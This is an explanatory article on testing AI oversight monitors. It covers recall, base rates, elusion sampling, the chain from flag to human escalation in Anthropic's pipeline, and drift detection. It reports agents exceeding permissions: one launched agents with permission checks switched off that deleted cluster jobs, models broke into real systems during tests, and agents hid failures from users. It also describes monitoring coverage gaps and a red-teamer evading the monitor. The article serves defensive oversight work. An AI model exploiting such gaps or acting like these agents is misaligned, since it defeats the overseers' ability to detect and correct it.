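In most of OpenAI's own tests where agents had misbehaved, recall was fairly high and low specificity reduced the combined score. The main exception was a test in which agents hid from users that their tools were broken. There, missed cases lowered the score. In the maths and physics tests, there was no sound way to define a harmless case, so Guan and colleagues set specificity to 1, which makes the score equal to recall. Anyone using the combined score should ask for recall and specificity as well.

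### Base rates and the reviewers' time

Even good rates can produce an unmanageable queue. Suppose that a company's agents produce a million trajectories a week, of which 100 are bad, and that its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate:

- Bad cases flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Harmless cases flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Precision: 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

A reviewer would read about 112 flags for each bad case. On a test set where half the cases are bad, like *AutoMonitor-Bench*, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.9%. A company can therefore learn almost nothing about its own queue from precision measured on a balanced test set.

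The company can instead start from the time its reviewers have. If each flag takes five minutes, 10,089 flags take 841 hours. Three reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on flags have 90 hours, enough for 1,080. Suppose that the tester has measured the monitor at three thresholds:

| Flag at a score of | Recall | False alarm rate | Bad cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
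| 5 or more | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 |
| 7 or more | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 89 |
| 9 or more | 40% | 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 29% | 12 |

In 90 hours, the reviewers have just enough time to read every flag at the threshold of 7, and they would find 70 bad cases. The threshold of 5 catches 20 more bad cases, but the reviewers could read only about a tenth of its flags. If they picked them at random, they would find about 10 bad cases. The lower threshold is better only if the company hires more reviewers or adds a second-stage filter, which will also miss some bad cases.

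Companies run monitors with false alarm rates of about 0.1%, well below the rates in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. Anthropic's internal monitors, for example, flag at most about two transcripts in a thousand, so their false alarm rate can't be much above 0.2%.

The best threshold also depends on the harm. A company might accept 112 flags per bad case for deleted databases but not for untidy code. It could then use a lower threshold for deletions, if the tester has measured the rates for deletions separately. Apollo Research found that most models scored deletions more accurately than failures to follow instructions, so a figure averaged over both would be wrong for each.

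### How many bad cases a test needs

Measured recall is an estimate, and a poor one when the test contains few bad cases. Suppose a monitor catches all five bad cases in a test. If its true miss rate were 45%, it would still catch all five about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. So the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 45%.

The general rule for a test with no misses is:

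highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of bad cases. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, the monitor has to catch 299 out of 299, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is just under 0.05. For larger tests, a handy approximation is 3 ÷ n.

| Bad cases, all caught | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
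| 299 | 1.0% |

If the monitor catches 298 of 299 bad cases, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 1.6%. To get back under 1%, the tester would need 473 bad cases with no more than one miss. The tester should choose the number of cases in advance, because adding more until the figure looks good would be cheating.

It helps to report a range for a monitor's recall, the share of bad cases it catches. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 bad cases, a standard 95% interval for its recall runs from about 83% to 94%. Another monitor that catches 86 of a different 100 bad cases may be just as good.

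The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. The reviewers in the earlier example depend on a false alarm rate below 0.1%, and to support that figure, the monitor has to process 2,995 harmless cases without flagging any. Harmless cases are easier to find than bad ones, but experts still have to check that they're harmless.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the monitor will be used on. If a model produced 299 cases by rewording ten incidents, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 299. If all 299 cases are seeded deletions, the result applies only to seeded deletions.

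Collecting this many bad cases by random sampling would take a lot of reading. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that estimating recall to within five percentage points in a legal document search requires about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, finding that many means reading about 38,500. If one trajectory in 10,000 is bad, finding 385 bad ones would mean reading about 3.85 million trajectories.

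### Correcting a count for the monitor's errors

Companies may also want to know how common bad cases are. The share of cases that the monitor flags is a poor estimate because it leaves out misses and includes false alarms. A tester who knows the monitor's error rates can correct this share using the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard method that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models that judge other models' answers.

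Flags come from two sources, bad cases that the monitor catches and harmless cases that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a monitor flags 12% of cases, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. At that rate, the monitor correctly flags 80% of the 9.3%, which is 7.5% of all cases, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 90.7%, which is 4.5% of all cases, for a total of 12%.

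The denominator of the formula is informedness again, since specificity minus one is the negative of the false alarm rate. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction becomes unstable when informedness is small, because dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. An informedness of 0.25 magnifies errors three times as much as one of 0.75.

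Rare bad cases cause trouble even when the monitor is good. In the earlier example, the monitor flags 1.0089% of a million trajectories, with 90% recall and 99% specificity. The formula gives the right answer, 0.01%, if those rates are exact. But the tester only has estimates of them:

| Estimated specificity | Corrected true rate | Bad cases in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.10% | Fewer than none |
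| 99.0% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 99.1% | 0.12% | About 1,200 |

If the measured false-alarm rate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the estimated number of bad cases can be 1,200, or an impossible negative number, when the true number is 100. An error that size is ordinary, because it is the standard error of a test with 10,000 harmless cases. To reduce the standard error to half the true rate of bad cases, the tester would need about four million labelled harmless cases, more than the traffic the company wanted to measure.

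The formula also fails if the monitor flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an AI agent that takes food and drink orders and an automatic check meant to fail bad conversations. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, where human reviewers found 23 defects. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and ignored the quality scores from a language model. With a recall of zero and no false alarms, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so no correction can recover the number of bad cases from the monitor's flags.

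Fiedler warns against borrowing error rates from another setting. In a test on biology questions, one judge had an informedness of 0.53 when it graded answers from one model and 0.18 when it graded answers from another. Applying the same correction to two models can even reverse which one appears better. A company should therefore measure a monitor's error rates on the same agent and kind of work as the flags it wants to correct.

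The correction works well for common problems, such as agents that ignore instructions in a tenth of their sessions. For rare problems, directly examining what the monitor missed works better.

### Sampling the cases that the monitor did not flag

Lawyers have faced this problem for decades. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions, and software selects which ones people read. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched a document collection until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. Because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, their results gave no sign that they had missed most of the relevant ones.

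Lawyers use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant documents their search software missed. People read a random sample of the documents that the software discarded and count the relevant ones. For an AI monitor, the equivalent sample comes from the trajectories that it did not flag.

Suppose a monitor leaves a million items unflagged, and experts find three bad ones in a random sample of 3,000. That rate of 0.1% implies about 1,000 missed cases in the million. If the experts also confirmed 90 bad cases among the flagged items, the monitor's recall is about 90 ÷ (90 + 1,000), or 8%. Because the sample contains only three bad cases, the 95% interval for the number missed is wide, from about 200 to 2,900. But even with 200 missed, recall would be only about 30%, so the sample is enough to reject a claim of 90% recall.

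Such a claim is much harder to confirm. If the monitor really has missed only 10 cases in a million, a sample of 3,000 will contain none of them 97% of the time. But by the same arithmetic as before, finding none only shows that the monitor has probably missed fewer than about 1,000. With 90 confirmed cases, recall could then be as low as 8%. A clean elusion test is therefore good evidence against thousands of missed cases, but not against hundreds.

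The tester can use the experts' time better by sampling more heavily from trajectories that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. The tester then has to estimate the misses in each group separately. If 20,000 trajectories scored just below the threshold and experts find three bad ones in a sample of 2,000, that suggests about 30 misses in the group. The tester still needs to sample the other 980,000, because the monitor may have scored the worst failures as entirely harmless.

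An elusion test also assumes that people judged the flagged cases correctly. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, works through an invented case with five million documents. Sampling only the documents that the software discarded gives a recall of 76%. Sampling the documents that people read as well lowers recall to 37%, because they had marked many relevant ones irrelevant. The author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, which ACEDS cites, found a similar gap. An elusion test gave a recall of 100%, while an expert's blind review of a sample from the whole collection gave 64%, because human reviewers had rejected relevant documents. In April 2025, a US federal judge ordered a company that had proposed only an elusion test to sample its full set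 of documents.

For a monitor, this means sampling both the flags that reviewers dismissed and the cases that never reached them. The experts should label these samples blind too, since people who know the monitor passed every case will expect to find nothing wrong.

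## Testing the whole path from AI action to human decision

Recall covers only one step between an agent's bad action and a person's decision to respond. A company also needs to know how many bad actions make it through every step and lead to that decision.

### Multiplying the steps

The share of bad actions that someone escalates is a product of four rates:

share escalated = coverage × first-stage recall × survival through the second-stage filter × the reviewer's rate of escalation

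Each rate is a share of only the cases that got through the previous step. For example, survival is the share of correctly flagged bad cases that the filter lets through to a person.

Anthropic has published enough about monitoring its own agents to fill in a rough example. The recall and survival figures below come from its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The coverage figure draws on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is that summarizes a later Anthropic document.

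| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.5 | Assumed. About half of the text from agent programs reached the main monitor, but bad actions may not be spread evenly. |
| First-stage recall | 0.87 | Measured on long test transcripts |
| Survival through the filter | 0.8 | Measured on only five planted transcripts |
| Reviewer's rate of escalation | 0.9 | Assumed |

0.5 × 0.87 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.31

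On these figures, reviewers would escalate 31% of bad actions, but a board told only about the 87% recall might expect to hear about nearly nine in ten.

The formula is also useful for deciding what to fix. A perfect monitor would raise the result only from 31% to 36%, while running the existing monitor on all traffic would raise it to 63%. (In practice the gain would be smaller, because twice as much traffic means about twice as many flags for the same reviewers.)

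Coverage is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because companies measure the share of traffic the monitor reads, while the formula requires the share of bad actions it reads. If a monitor reads half of the traffic but four-fifths of the bad actions happen in the other half, coverage is 0.2 and the result falls to 13%.

A tester can also measure the whole path directly. Test agents, running from ordinary employees' accounts, carry out 100 seeded actions, such as deleting dummy files that look valuable, and the tester counts how many the reviewers escalate. If they escalate 31, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 41%. This method needs no assumptions about how the steps interact, but the total doesn't show at which step the other 69 were missed, so the tester should record the last step that each case reached. The test agents also have to act where real agents act, because pasting transcripts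 into the monitor's input wouldn't test whether the monitor covers those places.

### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic's April 2026 update assesses the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its staff used heavily as an agent and that it had released only to a small group of customers. The update describes an offline pipeline with two monitors, both built on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The completion-only monitor reads the agent's response at one step, including its reasoning. The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads what came before that response.

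| Traffic from most internal users | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Completion-only | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion-only | 5% |
| Steps where the agent takes an action, from the most common agent programs | Prompt-and-completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt-and-completion | 0.2% |
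| All traffic, as an extra sample | Prompt-and-completion | 0.02% |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt-and-completion | All |

An agent usually takes many actions in a session, so a 25% sample of actions reaches well over 25% of sessions. If the sampling is independent, the monitor reads at least one action from a ten-action session 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). At a 0.2% sampling rate, that chance is only 2%. Coverage therefore depends heavily on which program an employee uses to run the agent.

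Anthropic acknowledges that the gaps in monitoring coverage follow a pattern an agent could in principle predict. But when it asked its models to guess the pipeline's most important weaknesses, they didn't name the ones Anthropic already knew about. It concludes that incomplete coverage probably works like a fixed reduction in recall, and that Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit the gaps reliably. If that's right, multiplying recall by coverage is reasonable for deliberate attacks. It is less reliable for accidents, because the employees and systems that aren't monitored may also be the ones where an accident would do the most damage.

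### How many test cases the monitors flagged

Anthropic tested the completion-only monitor on conversations with three models that it had deliberately trained to misbehave, and the monitor flagged all three. It also flagged 96% of conversations from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents attempt harmful side tasks, even though Anthropic had chosen those conversations for their stealthiness. It flagged only 72% of single synthetic responses. In some of the responses it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it, so part of the gap depends on whether such responses should count as bad. A whole conversation also gives the monitor several chances to flag something, and with two independent chances at 72% each, it would catch 92%.

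For the prompt-and-completion monitor, Anthropic compared an early version, which gave its verdict straight away, with a later one that reasoned in writing first.

| Test set | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that staff made in a red-teaming exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
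| Internal test set, including all the cases above, as long transcripts | 81% | 87% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, with the agent's extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in Minimal-LinuxBench (69 cases) | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, as long transcripts | 68% | 63% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The 87% in the worked example comes from the fourth row. With the 63% from MonitorBench Hard instead, the end-to-end figure would be 23%.

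The seven real transcripts deserve more attention than their number suggests, because nobody wrote them as tests. Five out of seven is 71%, but the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 96%, which is too wide to establish that the monitor does worse on real cases than on synthetic ones. The 71% may even overstate the monitor's performance. Anthropic notes that people or other systems "often" found this sort of transcript independently of the pipeline, which implies that the pipeline found some of them.

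In external red-teaming by a METR staff member, the best human attack strategy got past the monitor nearly every time, so these recall figures don't apply to an agent that knows the monitor's weaknesses.

The last row matters for the rest of the path. The later version flags about three times as much ordinary traffic as the early one, and the additional flags all go to the second-stage filter. If the number of cases that people can read stays the same, the filter has to become stricter, and some of the gain in recall may disappear there. (The 1% is also well above the one or two flags per thousand transcripts that Pistillo and colleagues give for Anthropic's most-used platform. The two figures may count different units.)

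### What the filter removed

The second stage discards common kinds of false alarm, which removes 95% of the flags from the prompt-and-completion monitor. A summarising tool then picks out the most worrying of those left. Anthropic reports that people see around 30 summaries a week and that researchers review about 50 trajectories by hand.

Pistillo and colleagues put the number of flags at roughly 100,000 a week. A filter that removed 95% of those would leave 5,000, and 50 reviews would cover 1% of them. This implies that the summarising tool does much of the narrowing. To be reviewed, a bad case has to look worse than almost everything else that got through the filter that week, so its chance of review depends on how bad the other cases look.

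Anthropic tested this stage once, by inserting the five transcripts from its red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic. Four reached the researchers, which gives the 80% in the worked example. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 28% to 99%, and this uncertainty alone means the end-to-end figure could be anywhere from 11% to 39%. To estimate the rate to within ten percentage points, Anthropic would need to plant about 60 transcripts.

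It is also unclear whether the filter lost the fifth transcript, because the early version of the monitor had flagged only four of the same five. If that version was running during the test, the filter may have passed everything it received, and multiplying by 0.8 would count the monitor's miss twice. Recording where each planted case stopped would show which stage lost it.

The pipeline failed more seriously in two real incidents. In each, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this probably happened because the second stage concentrates on its high-risk pathways, such as an agent sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. It also says that the deletions clearly violated what the users wanted and that it would like the pipeline to surface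 such cases.

The survival rate therefore depends on the kind of failure. On the available evidence, it is four out of five for staged sabotage and zero out of two for accidental mass deletion. Two cases are very few, but the loss has a plausible cause that would affect the next accidental deletion in the same way. A company that cares about both kinds of failure should calculate the product for each.

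Anthropic did not run a comparable test on the filter for the completion-only monitor, and it regularly changed the second-stage filters without checking how the changes affected recall. It also did not test the whole path with transcripts written to evade detection. The 80% figure therefore comes from a single test of one version of one filter.

Later measurements were less favourable. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter's review of the August document, reports that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but lost most of the true positives on two test sets. If fewer than half of the true positives survive that stage, the result in the worked example falls below 20%. Thezvi argues that losing true positives roughly at random is probably tolerable, because a frequent problem would still show up, but that losing them in a predictable pattern is dangerous.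 The two deletions look like such a pattern.

### What the reviewers and repeated attempts add

There is less evidence about the last rate. Anthropic says that when a researcher finds strange behaviour, someone reports it on the company's internal Slack and staff decide how much effort to spend on it. They are less likely to investigate rare failures that have no clear route to a major incident. Anthropic did not evaluate how well these investigations catch misaligned models, so the 0.9 in the example could be far off.

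OpenAI's experience suggests how this step can fail and prevent a timely response, even when the earlier steps worked. According to a September letter from US Representative Greg Casar (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its internal teams saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated the significance of this. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

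A path that misses many individual incidents can still catch an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. If each of five attempts had an independent 31% chance of escalation, reviewers would escalate at least one 85% of the time. Anthropic relies on a similar argument. It expects that a model which attacked at all would probably attack several times, so Anthropic's monitoring would produce evidence of egregious behaviour.

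Its supporting calculation is weaker than it looks. Suppose an agent has many good opportunities to attack and takes each at random, with the probability that makes exactly one attack most likely. The chance of exactly one attack is about 37%, so 63% of the time the agent attacks either never or at least twice. But that 63% includes the 37% of cases in which the agent never attacks. Among agents that do attack, about 58% attack exactly once. Attempts of the same kind are also not independent, since a filter that discards one accidental deletion will tend to discard the next four.

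Anthropic also finds problems outside this pipeline. Staff review much of the agents' work, and the security team watches for intrusions. The pipeline's own successes include catching several of the most important dangerous actions during Mythos Preview's deployment and some cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. The product is an estimate of how much a company can expect from this path alone.

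### The agent that no monitor saw

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a case in which the first rate in the formula was zero. As ai.rud.is describes it, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's use of AI, and the offline monitors did not cover it. Old, unreviewed instructions caused the agent to launch more agents with their permission checks switched off. Those agents were not monitored either, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

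People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this without a record of what the agent did. The missing coverage therefore left Anthropic without a warning or a confirmed explanation. Anthropic says blocking controls it has since introduced would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the permission checks. Its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

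No improvement to the monitor's recall would have helped here. An elusion test wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the session was never in the population the test samples.

### Eleven months without filters or flags

A larger gap affected a different kind of monitor, the classifiers Anthropic runs to block its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted those people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that the classifiers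 are meant to stop.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so nothing from these platforms reached a reviewer. The flag log would have looked the same whether the contractors were behaving perfectly or the classifiers were off.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from everyone else. Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

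That is fairly reassuring, but it depends on the recall of the search. The 30 extra transcripts came from red-teaming, so the readers could learn nothing from them about ordinary conversations that Sonnet 5 wrongly passed. It would have been a better use of their time to read a sample of the ordinary conversations it passed.

The gap also undermined a published risk assessment. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off for contractors, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included real-time classifiers, which Anthropic assessed through bug bounties and other red-teaming. Those methods test whether someone can get past a running classifier, but not whether it runs on all the traffic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has since changed the February rating to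 "low" and said the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Incidents found by searching old transcripts

When records exist, a company can search them for what its monitors missed. Anthropic did this in July 2026 and found that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected, which Anthropic attributes to a misconfiguration.

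The search had the same weaknesses as a monitor. It covered only tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it initially missed the fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A wider search followed in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts (1.9%) for closer review, The Next Web reports. That was far too many for people to read, so Anthropic used its own models for much of that review.

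The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The earliest of the first three happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Casar points out that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and argues that nothing in the company's reply to Congress suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also objects that Anthropic withheld the logs. Without them, nobody outside the company can evaluate its assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour.

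The criticism about detection is largely fair. Anthropic itself says that its monitoring work overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, and sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. However, Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could eventually reconstruct what happened, which it couldn't do for the agent that deleted the cluster jobs.

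Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reading them. A test environment that is supposed to be offline should produce no outside connections, so a simple rule could have flagged the first one without a language model having to judge the agent's intentions. The logs are also independent of the transcript, where a model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation will describe everything it does as part of an exercise.

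Anthropic has since added a classifier that detects when a model probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company now asks outside evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor network activity continuously. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

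### Sending a regular test signal

The easiest way to guard against a disconnected monitor is to send it something it should flag. A scheduled program can submit an obviously bad case through every route that real traffic takes, including contractor platforms and agents launched by other agents. It then checks that the monitor raised a flag, that the log recorded it and that the case reached the reviewers' queue. If this test had been run on the contractor platforms in May 2025, it would have failed on the first day. Financial auditors have long planted fictitious transactions in clients' systems for a similar purpose.

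An obvious test case shows only that the path is connected. To estimate how many realistic cases get through, the tester needs to plant less obvious ones, and reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted. Planted cases take up reviewers' time. If reviewers see 30 summaries a week, planting 60 cases at once would displace real cases and one another. Planting two a week would displace few real cases, but it would take 30 weeks to reach 60.

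The tester can check changes to the filter without using the queue by running the old and new versions on a stored week of traffic that contains known bad cases, then comparing what each version surfaces. If Anthropic had included accidental deletions in such a set, it might have noticed the problem before the filter discarded two real ones.

### Listing what nobody monitors

An inventory of traffic has to start from a source other than the monitoring system, which by definition has no record of what it doesn't see. Billing data, access keys and cluster logs all show that a model was running. Every account that used a model should match a line in the inventory, and each line should give the following:

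- who is responsible for the traffic and what the agents can change or delete;
- which monitors read it, at what sampling rate, and whether they can block an action;
- whether the company keeps the transcripts, and for how long;
- why any of it is exempt, who approved this, and when the exemption ends.

The most urgent lines are those with high permissions and no monitoring, even if they account for little traffic. The agent on the sensitive cluster would have been near the top, and an end date on the contractors' exemption would have forced someone to review it.

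Some gaps in monitoring are deliberate. Thezvi reports that by August, Anthropic was excluding some non-coding uses from offline monitoring, as well as steps in which the agent called no tools, on the theory that such a step can't be dangerous. Thezvi objects that a company should never leave any area completely unmonitored, even when it can't think of anything that might go wrong there, and suggests monitoring a small random sample of everything. Such a sample won't find rare events, but it takes little effort and can reveal that the traffic in an exempt category isn't what the company thought.

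In the longer term, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to analyse them, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It has not reached that state. In the meantime, the inventory is useful for measuring how much is missing.

### Raising an alarm when the flags stop

Companies usually set alarms for too many flags, but they also need one for too few. That alarm has to compare the number of flags with the number expected for that amount of traffic. Comparing it with past numbers isn't enough, because in the contractor gap flag recording was off from the beginning, so there was never a drop to detect.

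Sonnet 5's later search flagged 1,197 transcripts over eleven months, which suggests an expected rate of about 25 flags a week. If flags arrive independently and a period should contain m of them on average, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ. At this rate, five flags are expected in about a day and a half. The chance of seeing none in that time is 0.7%, so a silence that long justifies an investigation. Red-teaming exercises produce flags in bursts, so a sensible limit for this traffic would be longer, perhaps a week, but still far shorter than eleven months.

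For a source that should produce one flag a month, the same rule means waiting five months, so the test signal is the better check.

The company should also track the number of flags per thousand transcripts, the share of flags that the filter passes, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. If the filter suddenly passes nothing, the second figure will drop to zero while the monitor's own flag count still looks normal.

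### Measuring the time to detection

Time to detection runs from the bad action to when a person recognises it as a problem. Companies often report the time from learning of a problem to responding, which can be much shorter. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had used an improperly obtained access key to reach its models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

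The response can also be slow compared with the speed of software. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, and argues that responses measured in days are too slow for agents. A company can find the slow step by recording when the agent acted, the monitor flagged the action, a reviewer opened the case, someone recognised the problem and someone stopped the agent. In the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, most of the delay came after a person had started the review.

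Seeded cases let testers measure these times before anything goes wrong. The common mistake is to average only the cases that someone found. Suppose a tester plants ten cases, and reviewers recognise six of them after 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours but never find the other four. The average for the six is 2.8 hours, but it leaves out the four misses. Counting all ten, reviewers found 20% within an hour and 60% within a day, and the median detection time was 5 hours. If the four missed cases had been real, they would have gone undetected until someone noticed the damage.

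## Validating drift detectors

A drift detector compares one period of data with another, so planting a single bad case won't test it. The tester has to find out how often the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed, how large a change has to be before it raises one, how long it takes to raise one, and whether its alarms are related to declines in the monitored model's performance.

### Three kinds of change

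Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. Three things can change after the bank has tested it:

- **The inputs.** The bank attracts younger applicants, but a young applicant with a given income is as likely to default as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- **How common each outcome is.** Defaults rise from 3% of loans to 6%, but defaulters' applications look the way defaulters' applications always did. This is label shift, or prevalence shift in medicine.
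- **The relation between inputs and outcomes.** Interest rates rise, and people who would once have repaid now default, although their applications look the same. This is concept drift.

Banks monitor inputs so that they don't have to wait for outcomes. A bank has every application, so it can detect a change in inputs immediately. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with a predicted default rate of 5%. The bank has to wait 12 months before it can check whether about five of them defaulted.

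A change in how common the outcomes are often shows up in the model's predictions. If there are more defaulters but they look the same as before, the model will give more high-risk scores. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) relies on an earlier proof that, if only the outcome rates can have changed, they have changed if and only if the distribution of the model's predictions has, provided that the model is informative enough. (For a yes-or-no model, this means that its informedness isn't zero.) But new kinds of applicant can also change the predictions, so an alarm on the outputs doesn't identify the cause. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work showing that mistaking a change in inputs for a change in prevalence, and recalibrating the model accordingly, can make its probabilities less accurate.

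Pure concept drift can't be detected without the correct answers, because the inputs look the same as before, and so do the model's scores and any statistic computed from either. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model for collecting overdue debts, which can appear stable while inflation erodes customers' ability to pay.

### The population stability index

Banks' usual statistic for the inputs is the population stability index. The analyst sorts the reference data into groups and records the share in each, then does the same for the new data. For each group, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the shares, and adds up the results:

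index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose that 50% of applicants were in the low-risk group, 30% in the medium-risk group and 20% in the high-risk group, and that the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Group | Old share | New share | Change | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
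| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **Index** | | | | | **0.063** |

The customary rule is that an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may require rebuilding the model. The index here is 0.063, so the bank would do nothing, even though the high-risk group has grown by half.

The rule has a weak basis. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace it to an example in a 1994 work by Lewis, who did not link the numbers to a particular size of shift or allow for chance variation between samples. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, note that people use the thresholds without reference to the rates of false alarms and misses. The thresholds also vary between sources. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures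 for medical AI, uses 0.2 as the threshold for a significant change.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes. With 50 borrowers in ten groups, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of the datasets when nothing had changed. With 200 borrowers, it practically never did. They also object that with 500 borrowers the index almost never reached 0.25 after a real shift. That objection is weaker because the shift they chose had a true index of 0.1, which under the rule warrants investigation at most.

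It is better to set the alarm line according to the sample size. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. For three groups, the line that chance alone would cross about 5% of the time is therefore 5.99 divided by the number of cases. With 50 applications the line is 0.12, so an index of 0.063 could easily be chance. With 1,000 applications the line is 0.006, and 0.063 is more than ten times as high. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a method that works for almost any statistic. It draws thousands of samples of the right size from the old shares, calculates the statistic for each, and sets the line at the value that only 5% of them exceed.

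### Comparing two samples

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares quantities such as loan size without grouping them, which would discard information. At every possible value, it compares the share of each sample at or below that value, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose each sample has 1,000 loans, and 60% of the reference loans but only 52% of this month's are for $10,000 or less. If no other gap is larger, the test statistic is 0.08. Chance alone would produce a statistic above about 0.061 only 5% of the time, so the detector raises an alarm.

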